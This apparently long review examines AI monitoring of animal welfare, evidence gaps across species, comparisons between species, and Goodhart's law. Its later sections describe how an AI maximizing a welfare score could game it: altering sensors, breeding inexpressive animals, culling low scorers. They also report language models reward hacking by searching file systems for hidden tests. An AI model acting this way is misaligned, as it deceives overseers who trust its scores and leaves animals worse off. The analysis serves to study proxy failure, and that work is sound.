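Commercial monitoring is spreading, mostly for purposes more modest than reading emotions. *3 ways artificial intelligence can improve pig health* (Brothwell, 2026) describes AI as a tool for managing health, welfare and performance on individual pig farms and across the industry. *AI trial listens for early welfare warnings in laying hens* (FarmingUK, 2026) reports a trial on British egg farms that uses sound to detect problems before they become serious. Such systems can be useful without measuring feelings. For example, a change in a flock's sound could lead a farmer to find a broken ventilator even if the program misidentified the hens' mood.

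For now a person has to act on the warning, so developers have to decide how certain a program should be before it raises an alarm. Suppose microphones in a barn pick up 10,000 calls a day, 100 of which signal real trouble. A sensitive setting might catch 90 of the 100 but also flag 5 percent of the other calls, giving 585 alarms a day, 495 of them false. A stricter setting might catch 60 and flag only 0.5 percent of the others, giving about 110 alarms. A farmer could check 110 alarms a day but not 585, so the stricter setting is probably more useful, although it misses 40 calls that mattered. *AI for One Welfare* warns that developers may make systems overlook problems just to keep the number of alarms manageable.

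The paper also describes a possible rebound effect, in which farmers rely on the monitor and spend less time looking at their animals. A stockperson who walks through a barn may notice a bullied hen that makes no sound. If the monitor replaces that walk, the hens could be worse off even though the monitor works as designed.

Supporters hope machines can monitor animals that nobody has time to watch now. Briefer and colleagues note that existing monitoring technology for pigs could not assess whether their emotions were pleasant or unpleasant, and they hope that a system based on the pigs' calls would help farmers track this part of welfare. *AI for One Welfare* adds that language models could explain complicated data to farmers in plain terms and in their own language. It also considers barns that AI might one day run without people.

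Critics doubt that animals will be the main beneficiaries of this monitoring. Payne (2026), in *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms*, reports their concern that pain-detection technology may do more to strengthen intensive farming than to improve it. *AI for One Welfare* partly shares this concern. It warns that if companies with purely commercial aims lead development, they may spread unvalidated measures, use them to keep more animals for profit, and withhold the data from farmers and public authorities. It also warns that if animal protection groups lead, they might promote measures of feelings too early, or produce systems that are too expensive or impractical for most farms.

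Supporters and critics could both be right. An alarm that saves a piglet from being crushed helps that piglet, but such alarms may also make it cheaper to keep sows in crowded barns with fewer staff. A farmer can respond to an alarm about a trapped piglet within a minute, while an alarm about a bare concrete floor would sound continuously until the farmer changed the building. Monitoring is therefore likely to reduce sudden, fixable problems more than constant ones caused by the farm's design.

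Accuracy figures can't show whether animals on monitored farms live better. Researchers would have to compare similar farms with and without the system, using measures the system doesn't produce, such as injuries, deaths and the animals' own choices. They would also need to count the animals on each farm, since a small improvement for each animal could come with a large increase in the number living in poor conditions.

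## Species with little or no welfare science

The evidence so far comes mostly from pigs, hens, cows, horses, dogs, mice and a few other animals that people farm, keep as pets or use in laboratories. According to *Taxonomic Bias Persists in Ecology and Evolution Research Despite Decades of Concern*, scientists have described more than 1.5 million animal species. *Scientific research on animal biodiversity is systematically biased towards vertebrates* reports that over 95 percent of described species are invertebrates. An AI whose objective included every animal that can feel would have to make decisions about many species whose welfare nobody has studied.

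### How uneven the evidence is

Welfare research is patchy even for farmed species. For *A review of existing scientific literature on welfare assessment of farmed species*, De Jong, Ouweltjes and colleagues (2025) searched for papers from 2013 to 2022 in which researchers assessed welfare on commercial farms or in slaughterhouses.

| Animals | Papers found |
|---|---|
| Dairy cattle | 79 |
| Atlantic salmon | 4 |
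| Rainbow trout | 4 |
| Quails | 0 |
| Common octopus, white leg shrimp and giant tiger prawn | 0 |
| Mealworms, crickets and honey bees | 0 |

Researchers had used 646 differently named indicators for dairy cattle and seven for geese, though some of the 646 are probably the same measure under two names. For most species, health indicators far outnumbered those for behaviour or mental state. For species with no indicators, such as shrimp and bees, a farmer who wanted a tested way to assess the animals would have found nothing in ten years of papers, though researchers may have tested them in laboratories.

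Fish farming has spread to new species much faster than welfare research has. *Fish welfare in farms* (Maia, Saraiva and Gonçalves-de-Freitas, 2024) contrasts about 26 main species of farmed land animal with hundreds of farmed fish species. Food Tank's *Aquaculture Is Expanding Fast* (2025) cites a 2021 count that found species-specific welfare information for only 84 farmed aquatic species. Another 231 species, accounting for 128 to 183 billion animals, had no welfare publications.

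Wild animals have received even less attention. When Harvey, Beausoleil and colleagues (2020) published *A Ten-Stage Protocol for Assessing the Welfare of Individual Non-Captive Wild Animals*, they knew of no published method for assessing free-roaming animals in their daily lives. Earlier assessments had mostly concerned what people do to wild animals, such as poisoning rodents or culling kangaroos. The existing research favours mammals. *Investigating Unused Tools for the Animal Behavioral Diversity Toolkit* counted 112 studies of how varied animals' behaviour is, a possible sign of welfare, and found that 84 were on mammals and none were on amphibians.

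Filling the gaps with indicators from the nearest studied species can be unreliable. *Improving welfare assessment in aquaculture* points out that many farmed aquatic species are less closely related to one another than sheep are to cows, so an indicator that works for salmon may not work for tilapia. Alvarado, Cerdá-Reverter and Espigares (2025), in *A functional framework for a comprehensive study of welfare in fishes*, report that white sturgeon and Atlantic cod swim more slowly when oxygen runs low, but brook charr swim faster. A monitor trained on cod to treat slow swimming as a warning would miss charr that were short of oxygen.

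### Asking experts

When there are few studies of a species, researchers often ask people who know it. Platto, Serres and colleagues did this in *Validation of indicators for the welfare assessment of captive Yangtze finless porpoises* (2025). The species is a small Chinese porpoise with just over 1,000 animals left in the wild. The researchers began with 37 possible indicators, taken from the few studies of these porpoises and from work on other captive cetaceans, mainly dolphins. They justified using work on other species on the grounds that related species with similar bodies and ways of life may have similar needs.

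They then sent a questionnaire to 57 experts, asking whether each indicator belonged in an assessment. Thirty replied, and an indicator needed a "yes" from at least 60 percent of them. The experts also suggested 12 new indicators. A second survey, which drew 33 replies, produced 18 more suggestions. Three of the researchers then met four times to settle the list, decide whether each indicator reflected good or bad welfare in porpoises, grade its importance from 1 to 3, and infer the feeling associated with it. Three outside experts reviewed the results. Forty-six indicators passed this process, and the team developed them into a protocol with 150 indicators.

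The researchers also rated their confidence in each inferred feeling from 0, for no animal data, to 3. This is the most useful feature of the method for an AI, because it separates observations of porpoises from guesses. The word "validation" in the title means only that experts agreed an indicator was worth including. Nobody put porpoises in better and worse conditions to see whether the indicators changed, and many of the experts may have been reasoning from the same dolphin studies. Platto and colleagues plan to test the protocol's validity and reliability in a later phase.

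Harvey and colleagues propose a stricter protocol for wild horses. An assessor learns what is normal for the species, lists every possible indicator, and finds a way to recognize individual animals. The assessor then discards indicators that can't be measured in the field or lack scientific validation, grades the horses on the rest, and attaches a confidence score.

They also separate signs of how a horse is faring now from warnings of how it may fare later. A thin horse is probably hungry now, but poor pasture and a falling birth rate are only warnings, because a particular horse may still be eating well. Most of the figures that wildlife biologists collect, such as survival and population size, are also warnings. Animals can survive for years in persistently unpleasant states, so an AI that judged a herd's welfare by its size could miss much suffering.

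Horses are an easy case for this protocol because vets have long scored body condition in domestic horses and researchers have developed a horse grimace scale. For a wild species with no domestic relative, an assessor who followed the same rules might have nothing left to grade by the grading stage. That result would accurately reflect the lack of evidence. Harvey and colleagues intend the protocol to expose such gaps, whereas an expert survey would produce a list despite them.

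### Starting from what a fish will work for

Alvarado and colleagues want fish welfare research to start from feelings, whereas most of it now starts from signs of bodily damage and stress, such as wounds, lost scales and raised cortisol. Visible damage usually appears only after a fish has been doing badly for some time, and raised cortisol can indicate either excitement or fear, in fish as in cows.

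Researchers have used the Bristol group's definition of affective states, which is based on rewards and punishers, to distinguish four kinds of state, two pleasant and two unpleasant. For example, a researcher could teach a sea bass that a blue light means food and a red light means a net.

| What happens | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| The blue light comes on, or food arrives | Pleasant | High |
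| The blue light comes on but no food follows | Unpleasant | Low |
| The red light comes on, or the net arrives | Unpleasant | High |
| The red light comes on but no net follows | Pleasant | Low |

A change in swimming or skin colour would be a promising sign of valence if it appeared in both pleasant conditions and in neither of the unpleasant ones. A change that appeared whenever food or the net arrived would only be a sign of arousal. The researcher needs to know only what this species will work to get and to avoid, not how fish express emotion.

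*Unexpected appetitive events promote positive affective state in juvenile European sea bass* takes a related approach, relying on features that emotions should have in any animal. An emotion should be positive or negative, vary in strength, outlast the event that caused it, and affect the animal's behaviour in other situations. Paul and Mendl note that the researchers who proposed these features also look for them in fruit flies.

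Alvarado and colleagues favour the judgement bias test for measuring how fish feel, and they would combine the result with measures of health. Relying so heavily on this test seems premature, because its average effect across species is small and researchers would have to develop a new training procedure for each of more than 200 farmed fishes. Simple choice and avoidance experiments would be a better starting point, because the definition already depends on them.

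Comparing farms with the wild takes less work. Maia and colleagues analysed 83 profiles of farmed aquatic species from the fair-fish database, which rates each species on ten criteria, including space, aggression and slaughter. If a fish lives at depths of two to three metres in the wild and some farms keep it in cages one metre deep, it gets a low rating for likely welfare on that criterion. If other farms use ponds three metres deep, it gets a high rating for potential welfare. At most 6.2 percent of species had a high likelihood of good welfare on any one criterion, and none did for stress or home range.

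These figures partly reflect the scoring rule, which bases likelihood on the worst farming conditions in the literature. The ratings also measure how natural a farm is. A fish that swims three metres down to escape herons might not miss the depth in a covered tank. Researchers could test this by letting the fish choose between deep water and shallow water under a cover.

### Trade-offs in crabs and bees

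Invertebrates pose a more basic problem, because scientists disagree about whether they feel anything. An animal can pull away from something harmful by reflex, so researchers have tested whether crustaceans and insects weigh harm against things they want, which a simple reflex would not involve.

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some kinds of shell to others. In *Pain experience in hermit crabs?* (2009), Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel reported giving crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and fewer of them left when the shell was of a kind they preferred. Most of the shocked crabs stayed in their shells. When the researchers offered them a new shell after the shocks had ended, these crabs approached it faster than unshocked crabs did, inspected it more briefly, and were more likely to move in.

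In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (2022), Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees drink sugar solution from feeders marked with different colours. Some feeders held a 40 percent solution but stood on pads heated to 55°C, hot enough to harm a bee. The others were unheated and held 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent sugar, depending on the trial. When all the feeders were equally sweet, the bees avoided the hot ones. As the unheated solution became weaker, they drank from the hot feeders more often. The bees relied on colours they had learned, so the choice must have involved the brain as well as the nerves that detect heat.

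A trade-off like this measures how much sweetness a bee will give up to avoid heat. If a bee were equally willing to drink 40 percent solution from a hot feeder and 20 percent solution from a cool one, avoiding the heat would matter to her about as much as the extra sweetness. Researchers could use the same method to compare other things that matter to bees, at least as far as bees act on them.

The experiments don't settle whether the bee feels the heat. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, observe that a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against a stronger position, presumably without feeling anything. People also constantly adjust their bodies to stay upright without being aware of it. The experiments are good evidence that crabs and bees don't respond to harm only by fixed reflexes. They are weaker evidence of pain, though they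 should make pain seem more likely than if the animals had reacted the same way regardless of what they stood to gain or lose.

### Transferring a trained classifier

An AI might instead learn the signs of feeling from well-studied species and apply them to less-studied ones. Earth Species Project, a nonprofit that applies AI to animal communication, describes a test of this idea in *Ungulate Emotional Valence*. The test uses the 3,181 calls that Lefèvre and colleagues collected from seven hoofed species. Unlike Lefèvre and colleagues, Earth Species Project tests a classifier on a species left out of training.

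The developers use the output of a pretrained sound network to train a simple classifier on positive and negative calls from six of the species, then test it on the seventh. They repeat this, leaving out each species in turn. If the classifier does well on goats without training on goat calls, it must have learned something that goats share with other hoofed animals. The project's description gives no scores, so it doesn't show whether the classifier transfers to new species.

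Even a high score could be misleading. The seven species include two pairs of close relatives, pigs with wild boars and domestic horses with Przewalski's horses, so when the developers leave out wild boars, the classifier still trains on pigs. A harder test would leave out both members of a pair. The proportion of negative calls may also differ between species, so balanced accuracy would be a fairer measure than the plain success rate.

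The developers also tried playing the training calls at 14 speeds, from half to double. This could help the classifier ignore differences in call length between species, but it could also teach the classifier to ignore length itself, which is one of the more consistent signs of valence in these animals.

There is already some evidence that close relatives can differ. In *Encoding of Emotional Valence in Wild Boar (Sus scrofa) Calls*, Maigrot, Hillmann and Briefer (2018) recorded 19 boars in four Swiss wildlife parks. They treated waiting for food and friendly contact as positive, and fights as negative. Of 87 squeals and screams, 81 came from fights. The researchers also measured the pitch of each call in detail, including its formants, the frequencies that the throat and mouth amplify.

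| Feature | Positive calls of wild boars | Positive grunts of domestic pigs |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Shorter | Shorter |
| Range of the third formant | Smaller | Smaller |
| Where most of the sound energy lies | Lower frequencies | Higher frequencies |
| Average frequency of the second and third formants | Lower | Higher |

In the last two rows, the species show opposite patterns. Suppose a classifier used only the distribution of energy and got 70 percent of pig calls right. If the pattern were exactly reversed in boars, it would get about 30 percent of boar calls right, which is worse than guessing. Its output would give no sign of the problem, because the boar calls would closely fit the pattern for the opposite feeling.

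Maigrot and colleagues' comparison relied partly on pig results that they hadn't yet published, and the boars and pigs were in different situations. About two thirds of the boars' positive calls came from animals waiting for food, so the contrast may have as much to do with hunger as with species. The main results did hold after the researchers adjusted for the boars' movement, a measure of arousal. They also report that call length varied with valence in domestic horses but not in Przewalski's horses, so even call length, the sign that pigs and boars share, isn't universal.

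Transfer therefore seems reasonable as a source of hypotheses. An AI could use a classifier trained on pigs to pick out boar calls worth investigating, then check them against what the boars approach and avoid. Without that check, it would be a mistake to treat the classifier's output as a measure of how boars feel. The check is at least as important for other wild species, since boars are about as close to a well-studied farm animal as a wild species can be.

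### Which checks still work

Any indicator for a new species, whether it came from experts, experiments or a classifier, would have to pass some of the five tests Mason describes. Some of these tests become much harder to apply as the species becomes less like humans.

| Test | Use in a distantly related species |
|---|---|
| Does the sign accompany feelings that people report? | Little use. A shrimp has no face that could grimace, and any shared sign may have a different cause. |
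| Does the sign appear in conditions the animal avoids? | Works for any animal that can learn to avoid or escape something, including many invertebrates. |
| Does it appear when survival or reproduction is threatened? | Works if researchers know how the animal's ancestors lived. |
| Do mood-altering drugs change it? | Doubtful. The same drug can do different things in different species. |
| Does it agree with signs already validated in this species? | Impossible at first, then increasingly useful. |

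The test based on threats to survival requires knowing which conditions were dangerous for a species' ancestors. Paul and Mendl point out that an unfamiliar place may frighten people when it is dark and rats when it is bright, because predators threatened their ancestors in different conditions. Researchers may not know this history for a deep-sea fish or a soil mite.

Researchers would start by testing indicators against what the animal avoids and, where they know enough, against what threatens its survival. They could then use the indicators that pass to validate others. This is workable, but two independent tests are more likely to agree on the same error than three or four. It also would not show whether the animal feels anything.

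### Whether, which and how much

An AI deciding how to treat an unstudied animal would need to know whether the animal feels anything, which of its states are good or bad, and how intense those states are. Evidence about one of these questions may not help answer the others.

Suppose a farmer crowds mealworms together in a tray. Let *P* be the probability that mealworms feel anything, and *q* the probability that crowding is unpleasant for them if they do. Let *B* be how bad it is for them if it is unpleasant, and *G* how good it is if it is pleasant. The expected harm to each mealworm is

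*P* × (*qB* − (1 − *q*)*G*).

If the AI has no idea whether mealworms like crowding, it might set *q* at one half and *B* equal to *G*. The expected harm is then zero, whatever the value of *P*. Proof that mealworms were sentient would make the question more important, but the AI would still need a choice experiment to learn whether to spread them out. If the experiment raised *q* to 90 percent and *P* were 20 percent, the expected harm would be 0.16*B*. The AI would still have to estimate *B*, which neither the proof of sentience nor the experiment would measure.

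The routes above mostly help identify which states are good or bad for an animal, and choice experiments do this best. Trade-offs give some information about the relative strength of an animal's motives, and people also use them as evidence of feeling. None of the routes measures intensity on a scale that would mean the same for a mealworm as for a pig.

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch sets out criteria for when to take seriously the possibility that an animal feels anything. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review them in detail. Birch calls an animal a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the animal's welfare and design precautions. If an animal qualifies, he thinks people should consider what precautions would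 be proportionate, and he would have panels of ordinary citizens decide that.

Birch counts all adult vertebrates as candidates, along with octopuses, squid, cuttlefish, crabs, lobsters, crayfish, some shrimps and all adult insects. Among behaviours, he gives most weight to trade-offs like those the hermit crabs made, but he also relies on brain structure. All adult insects have a brain region called the central complex, which may perform some functions of the vertebrate midbrain, so he extends the evidence from a few insect species to the rest.

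A second list contains "investigation priorities", for which the evidence falls short. It includes insect larvae (which include mealworms), spiders, snails, nematode worms and the shrimp suborder Dendrobranchiata, which contains the white leg shrimp and the giant tiger prawn. So some of the farmed invertebrates for which de Jong and colleagues found no welfare papers are not sentience candidates either.

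This partly results from how Birch defines a sentience candidate. Because the evidence has to be rich enough to guide precautions, an animal can fail to qualify simply because nobody has studied it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that some investigation priorities may be just as sentient as the candidates. Birch's category is a sensible guide for governments, which have to justify their rules with evidence. An AI would misuse the category if it treated every animal outside it as unfeeling, and would do better to treat the investigation priorities as a list of experiments to run. The reviewers also question the emphasis on particular brain regions, since several leading theories hold that consciousness depends on how parts of the brain are connected.

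### Comparing one species with another

Suppose researchers produced a good welfare scale for hens and another for trout. The hen scale might run from 0 for bare wire to 10 for deep litter, and the trout scale from 0 for a crowded tank to 10 for a roomy one. Setting both upper values at 10 is arbitrary. A hen can show how much she values litter compared with food, and a trout can do the same for space, but no animal chooses between being a hen with litter and a trout with space, so the data can't be used to work out how many hen points equal one trout point.

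Gaffney, Lavery and colleagues (2023) explain in *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* why people still want the exchange rate. Farmers dock piglets' tails, trim hens' beaks and clip salmon's fins, and a charity with a limited budget has to decide which practice to campaign against. An AI with a budget would have to make the same decision.

Browning pointed out that one of two squealing pigs may simply react more readily than the other. The same problem arises when comparing a pig with a trout. Any comparison has to assume that the two animals are similar in some respect. For example, one could assume that the same reaction means the same feeling in both, or that the worst pain each can feel is equally bad. Such assumptions are fairly safe for two pigs from the same litter but much less safe for a pig and a trout. If the assumption is stated, people who find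 it implausible can reject the comparison.

Some economists and philosophers have proposed an animal version of the QALY, or quality-adjusted life year, which health economists use to compare treatments. A year in full health counts as 1. If people would give up three months of life to avoid spending a year with a broken thighbone, that year counts as 0.75. Animals can't tell us what trade-offs they would make, so the proposal scores their lives with existing frameworks, such as by counting the basic needs a farm fails to meet. This assumes that the scoring rule weighs those needs as the animal would.

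To compare species, they multiply the result by the animal's "welfare potential", meaning how good or bad its life can be relative to a human's. One way to estimate this is to ask people how many years as a chimpanzee they would accept in exchange for a year of human life, which assumes that people can imagine being a chimpanzee. Another is to use a physical measure such as the number of neurons in the forebrain. A chicken has about 61 million and a human about 21 billion, a ratio of 0.0029. If a larger cage improved a hen's year by 0.25 animal QALYs, that would equal

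0.25 × 0.0029 = 0.0007 human QALYs.

At $580,000 per human QALY, the larger cage is worth about $420 per hen if the capacity for welfare rises in proportion to the number of neurons. But by the estimate cited at the start, a human's capacity is between one and about 100,000 times a chicken's, so the cage could be worth anywhere from $1.45 to $145,000 per hen. The proposal's supporters recognize this uncertainty and recommend testing whether a decision changes across plausible values. Here it would change for any cage that cost between $1.45 and $145,000 per hen.

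Gaffney and colleagues would use many measures. They start from a theory of welfare and choose cognitive, emotional, behavioural and neurological traits that might indicate a species' welfare range, the difference between how well and how badly it can fare at a given moment. An expert panel weights the traits, reviewers grade the evidence that each species has them, and a computer repeatedly draws possible values at random to produce an estimate with a range of uncertainty. The method also assumes that animals with more of these traits have more intense good and bad experiences. An animal that understands less about its pain might suffer less, but it might also suffer more, because it can't know that the pain will end.

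This method has a further problem with little-studied species, because their scores can depend more on how it treats missing research than on anything known about the animals. For example, if the method uses ten equally weighted traits, researchers might have found two in shrimp, ruled out one, and never looked for the other seven. The shrimp would then score 0.2 if the unknown traits count as absent, 0.9 if they count as present, and about 0.67 if they are assumed to be present at the same rate as the three tested traits.

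These choices matter most for the most numerous animals. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong put the number of insects at around 10<sup>19</sup>. If there were a 10 percent chance that insects had one-millionth of a human's sentience, their combined expected moral weight would equal that of 10<sup>12</sup> humans, more than 100 times the human population. An AI that added up expected welfare would then base most of its decisions on guesses about insects, the animals it knew least about. One reviewer is tempted to accept that humans deserve less priority, while the other would rather revise the principles that lead to that conclusion.

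Many decisions don't require weighing one species' welfare against another's. An AI choosing between two ways of keeping trout needs only a welfare scale for trout. If it could improve conditions for trout without making anyone else worse off, it needs to know only which conditions trout prefer. For most farmed fishes, researchers could identify these preferences by observing the fish in a divided tank for a few weeks.

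## What happens when a welfare measurement becomes the goal

Suppose researchers give a fish farm's AI a preference scale for trout that has passed every available test. The scale will still have some errors, and how much harm they do depends on how the AI uses it. The AI could treat the scale as evidence, alongside health records and a vet's advice. It could reject any plan that would lower the trout's score. Or it could make the score its objective and look for whatever raises it most.

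When the AI uses the scale as evidence, other information can outweigh an error in it. If the scale slightly overrates deep water, the farm may build some tanks deeper than the trout need.

A check is more likely to let a harmful plan through if the AI can keep trying. Suppose the check wrongly passes 5 percent of harmful plans. If the AI submits another harmful plan after each rejection, and the check's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through within 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92 percent.

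An indicator has to be most accurate when an AI maximizes it, because the AI picks the highest-scoring action it can find. An action can score highly because it is good for the trout or because the indicator overstates its benefit, and a wider search finds more of these overrated actions. The indicator therefore has to be accurate even for actions nobody has tried, but researchers can validate it only in the conditions they test.

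### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people use them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Imagine an AI that manages a pig-breeding company. Its objective is a comfort score, which a program calculates from signs of pain and distress in the pigs' faces. The AI could raise the score by giving the pigs straw and more space, or by breeding pigs with less expressive faces.

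| Action | Change in score | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Enrich the pens | +3 | +3 |
| Breed less expressive faces | +5 | −1 |

The AI chooses breeding, which leaves the pigs worse off than if it had done nothing. If it can combine breeding with enrichment and their effects are additive, the score rises by 8 but welfare rises by only 2, less than enrichment alone would have achieved. Past data might not reveal this problem, because the score would have tracked welfare perfectly on farms that differed only in straw and space.

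El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse the general problem by writing the score as

*M* = *G* + *ξ*,

where *G* is the true goal, in this case welfare, and *ξ* is the discrepancy between the two. For the pigs, *ξ* is 0 for enrichment and 6 for breeding. They then ask whether *M* and *G* still go together among the options with the highest scores. If the discrepancies follow a bell curve, very large ones are extremely rare, and the correlation among the top options fades only slowly. If large discrepancies are more common, raising the score may eventually do nothing for the goal, which they call weak Goodhart, or damage it, which they call strong Goodhart.

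They also derive a rough limit on how selective to be. If *ρ* is the correlation between the score and the goal across all options, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller top fraction than

√(1/*ρ*² − 1).

With a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about the top half of the options, and with 0.99 it is the top 14 percent. Safely selecting the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the earlier example, the average of ten hen measures had a correlation of 0.81 with how good the hen felt, so by this rule an AI using that average should discard at most the worst 28 percent of its options. The rule is too strict if large errors are rare, but nobody knows how a welfare indicator's errors are distributed across untried actions.

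These results depend on the assumption that the discrepancy is unrelated to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that without this assumption, maximizing the score can do unlimited damage, because the largest overestimates may occur where the goal is furthest from being met. This is a realistic worry for animals, since a pig too weak to grimace or squeal could look comfortable.

Browning and Veit (2023), in *Animal Welfare Science, Performance Metrics, and Proxy Failure*, argue that measurements have already become goals in welfare science, without any AI. Early researchers wanted other scientists to take them seriously, so they favoured measures of stress, such as heart rate and glucocorticoids, which didn't require them to mention feelings. Consumers, regulators and companies then rewarded reductions in stress. Browning and Veit argue that lowering these markers became more important than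 asking what was good for the animals, which is partly why the field neglected pleasure for so long. This is their interpretation of the field's history, and they don't measure the effect.

### Raising the score without helping the animals

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimizing a measure can fail to serve the goal. In the regressional case, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. In the extremal case, selection may lead to extreme conditions where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before. In the causal case, acting on the measure can break its causal link to the goal, and in the adversarial case, other agents with their own aims can exploit the measure. For an AI that looks after animals, it also helps to ask whether the AI would change the sensor, the animals' expressions,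 their preferences, or which animals exist.

The simplest way for an AI to raise a welfare score without improving welfare is to alter the sensor. It could point its cameras at the corner where contented pigs sleep, or make the microphones less sensitive. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing students' grades, which doesn't help them learn. The AI may not have to tamper with anything if its classifier already makes mistakes. One program, for example, often classified injured mice as free of pain after an injection of salt water.

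Some farming practices already change the outward signs of a problem more than the problem itself. Hens sometimes pull out each other's feathers, so an inspector might judge a flock by its plumage. *Edible Environmental Enrichments in Littered Housing Systems* reports that trimming chicks' beaks can greatly reduce plumage damage, injuries and deaths, but does not prevent the pecking. According to *Can Non-Beak Treated Hens be Kept in Commercial Furnished Cages?*, researchers generally think that injurious pecking reflects behavioural needs the hens cannot meet. *Plumage condition in laying hens* adds that trimming can cause chronic pain. The better plumage score partly reflects a real benefit, since trimming spares some hens serious wounds, but it overstates the flock's welfare because the unmet needs remain.

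Breeding can alter expression more permanently. In *Domestication constrains the ability of dogs to convey emotions via facial expressions*, Hobkirk and Twiss (2024) filmed captive wolves and rescue dogs and recorded their facial movements. They then tested how well a statistical method could predict, from these movements, the feeling that observers had inferred from the situation. The predictions matched the observers' labels 71 percent of the time for wolves and 65 percent for dogs, but only 6 percent for fear in dogs. Hobkirk and Twiss attribute much of the difference between wolves and dogs to the shorter muzzles and floppy ears of many breeds. However, the observers' labels may have been wrong, and the two groups lived in different conditions.

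People bred flat-faced dogs for their look, and as a side effect the dogs lost some facial expression, which can hide suffering. *A solution right under our nose?* found that owners reported more pain in purebred pugs than in two pug crosses, and suggests that even these reports may understate the pain because flat-faced dogs show less expression. An AI that bred pigs for a high comfort score would select for blank faces directly, so the effect could be much stronger.

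*Breeding for behavioural change in farm animals* calls animals bred in this way "stoics", because they suffer without showing it. It can be hard to tell whether an animal is a stoic. Pottinger's *Selective breeding to improve welfare in farmed fish* considers breeding rainbow trout with a smaller stress response, because fish farmers can't avoid stressing their fish, and stress harms growth and immunity. Such trout might feel less distress, or they might feel just as much and release less cortisol. Measuring their cortisol couldn't show which, because breeding would have changed the link between cortisol and distress.

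If the score depends on whether animals get what they want, an AI could raise it by changing what they want. It could keep mink from ever trying a pool, since swimming seems to create the desire to swim, or it could breed hens that don't care about litter. This isn't always cheating, because a hen that doesn't want litter and isn't bored without it may feel better in a bare pen than an ordinary hen would.

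*The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) discusses a harder case, breeding blind hens for egg farms. Many people are repelled by the idea, but anyone who cares only about welfare seems committed to accepting it if the hens would fare better. *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry* (Collins, Forkman and colleagues, 2011) found that blind chicks seemed less stressed by isolation than sighted ones. But they also weighed less, pecked less at their surroundings, stayed less close to the group, walked in circles and pecked at the air. The researchers concluded that blindness probably harmed the chicks' welfare. An AI whose objective was to reduce isolation stress would have counted blindness as an improvement.

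Finally, the AI could change which animals exist. Suppose nine hens have a score of 8 and a tenth has a score of 2. Killing the tenth raises the average from 7.4 to 8 without helping the others. Using the total instead would remove that incentive, provided a score of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the hen. But the AI could then double the total by replacing 1,000 hens that each score 5 with 10,000 that each score 1. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes a similar failure in colonial Hanoi, where officials paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats so they could breed.

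### Evidence from current AI systems

Current AI systems exploit flaws in their scores, which researchers call reward hacking. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left out deliberate manipulation of the score because the models it studied weren't capable of it, but warned that later models might be. In 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* reported that more capable systems are better at finding subtle flaws in their rewards. For example, language models trained on human ratings have learned to write longer answers, and some trained on mathematics have added correct but unnecessary steps.

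The 2026 evidence comes mostly from models that write and run code. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models programming problems in an environment where the answers could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, and some searched the file system for hidden tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models, in which the one with more reinforcement learning exploited flaws in 13.9 percent of cases and the other in 0.6 percent. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes that this behaviour is a structural result of having capable models optimize proxies, measurable stand-ins for what their designers want.

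None of these models was looking after animals. Gui thinks the behaviour is a shortcut learned from badly designed training rather than a sign of intelligence, so better training might reduce it. But in Gui's tests, the attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. If the same is true of animal care, an AI would be most likely to exploit its score where real improvement is difficult, such as in a crowded building that the owner can't afford to replace.

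### What a hen would want if she knew more

Even a score that no AI could exploit would reflect only how animals feel and what they choose now. Moret instead proposes aiming at their extrapolated volition, roughly what they would want if they knew more, and Ziesche relies on the same idea when an animal's choices would damage its health. But "knowing more" could mean several things for a hen.

| What the hen would know | Example | Could an experiment tell her? |
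|---|---|---|
| What each option is like | How it feels to use an outdoor run | Yes, by letting her try it |
| What each option leads to | Damp litter causes foot sores weeks later | Sometimes, if researchers can shorten the delay or teach her a signal |
| Facts she has no concepts for | The farmer plans to slaughter the flock next spring | No |

One view is that better-informed choice tests approximate an animal's extrapolated volition. Dawkins (2023), in *Farm animal welfare*, argues for improving farms according to what the animals themselves value. The battery hens in her early experiments changed their choice once they had tried the outdoor run. Researchers could similarly give trout information they can use. If one side of a tank loses oxygen every night, researchers could teach the trout that a blue light marks such places, then test whether the fish still choose that side during the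 day.

The opposite view is that the idea is meaningless for such animals. To have a wish about next spring's slaughter, a hen would need some concept of the future, of death, and of herself as the one who will die. Someone would have to add these concepts to her mind, and there are many ways to do it. One version of the hen might dread death as people do, while another might not care. Nothing about the actual hen seems to determine which version's wishes are truly hers.

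*Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?*, an essay on AI and the long-term future, imagines that anglerfish with enough power might fill galaxies with female pheromones and then dissolve their own brains. The essay uses this example to explain why humans might not want to give animals much influence over the future. But the example also shows how much an extrapolation depends on what it holds fixed. The essay gives the anglerfish enormous abilities but keeps their present drives. If those drives could change too, the outcome could be completely different.

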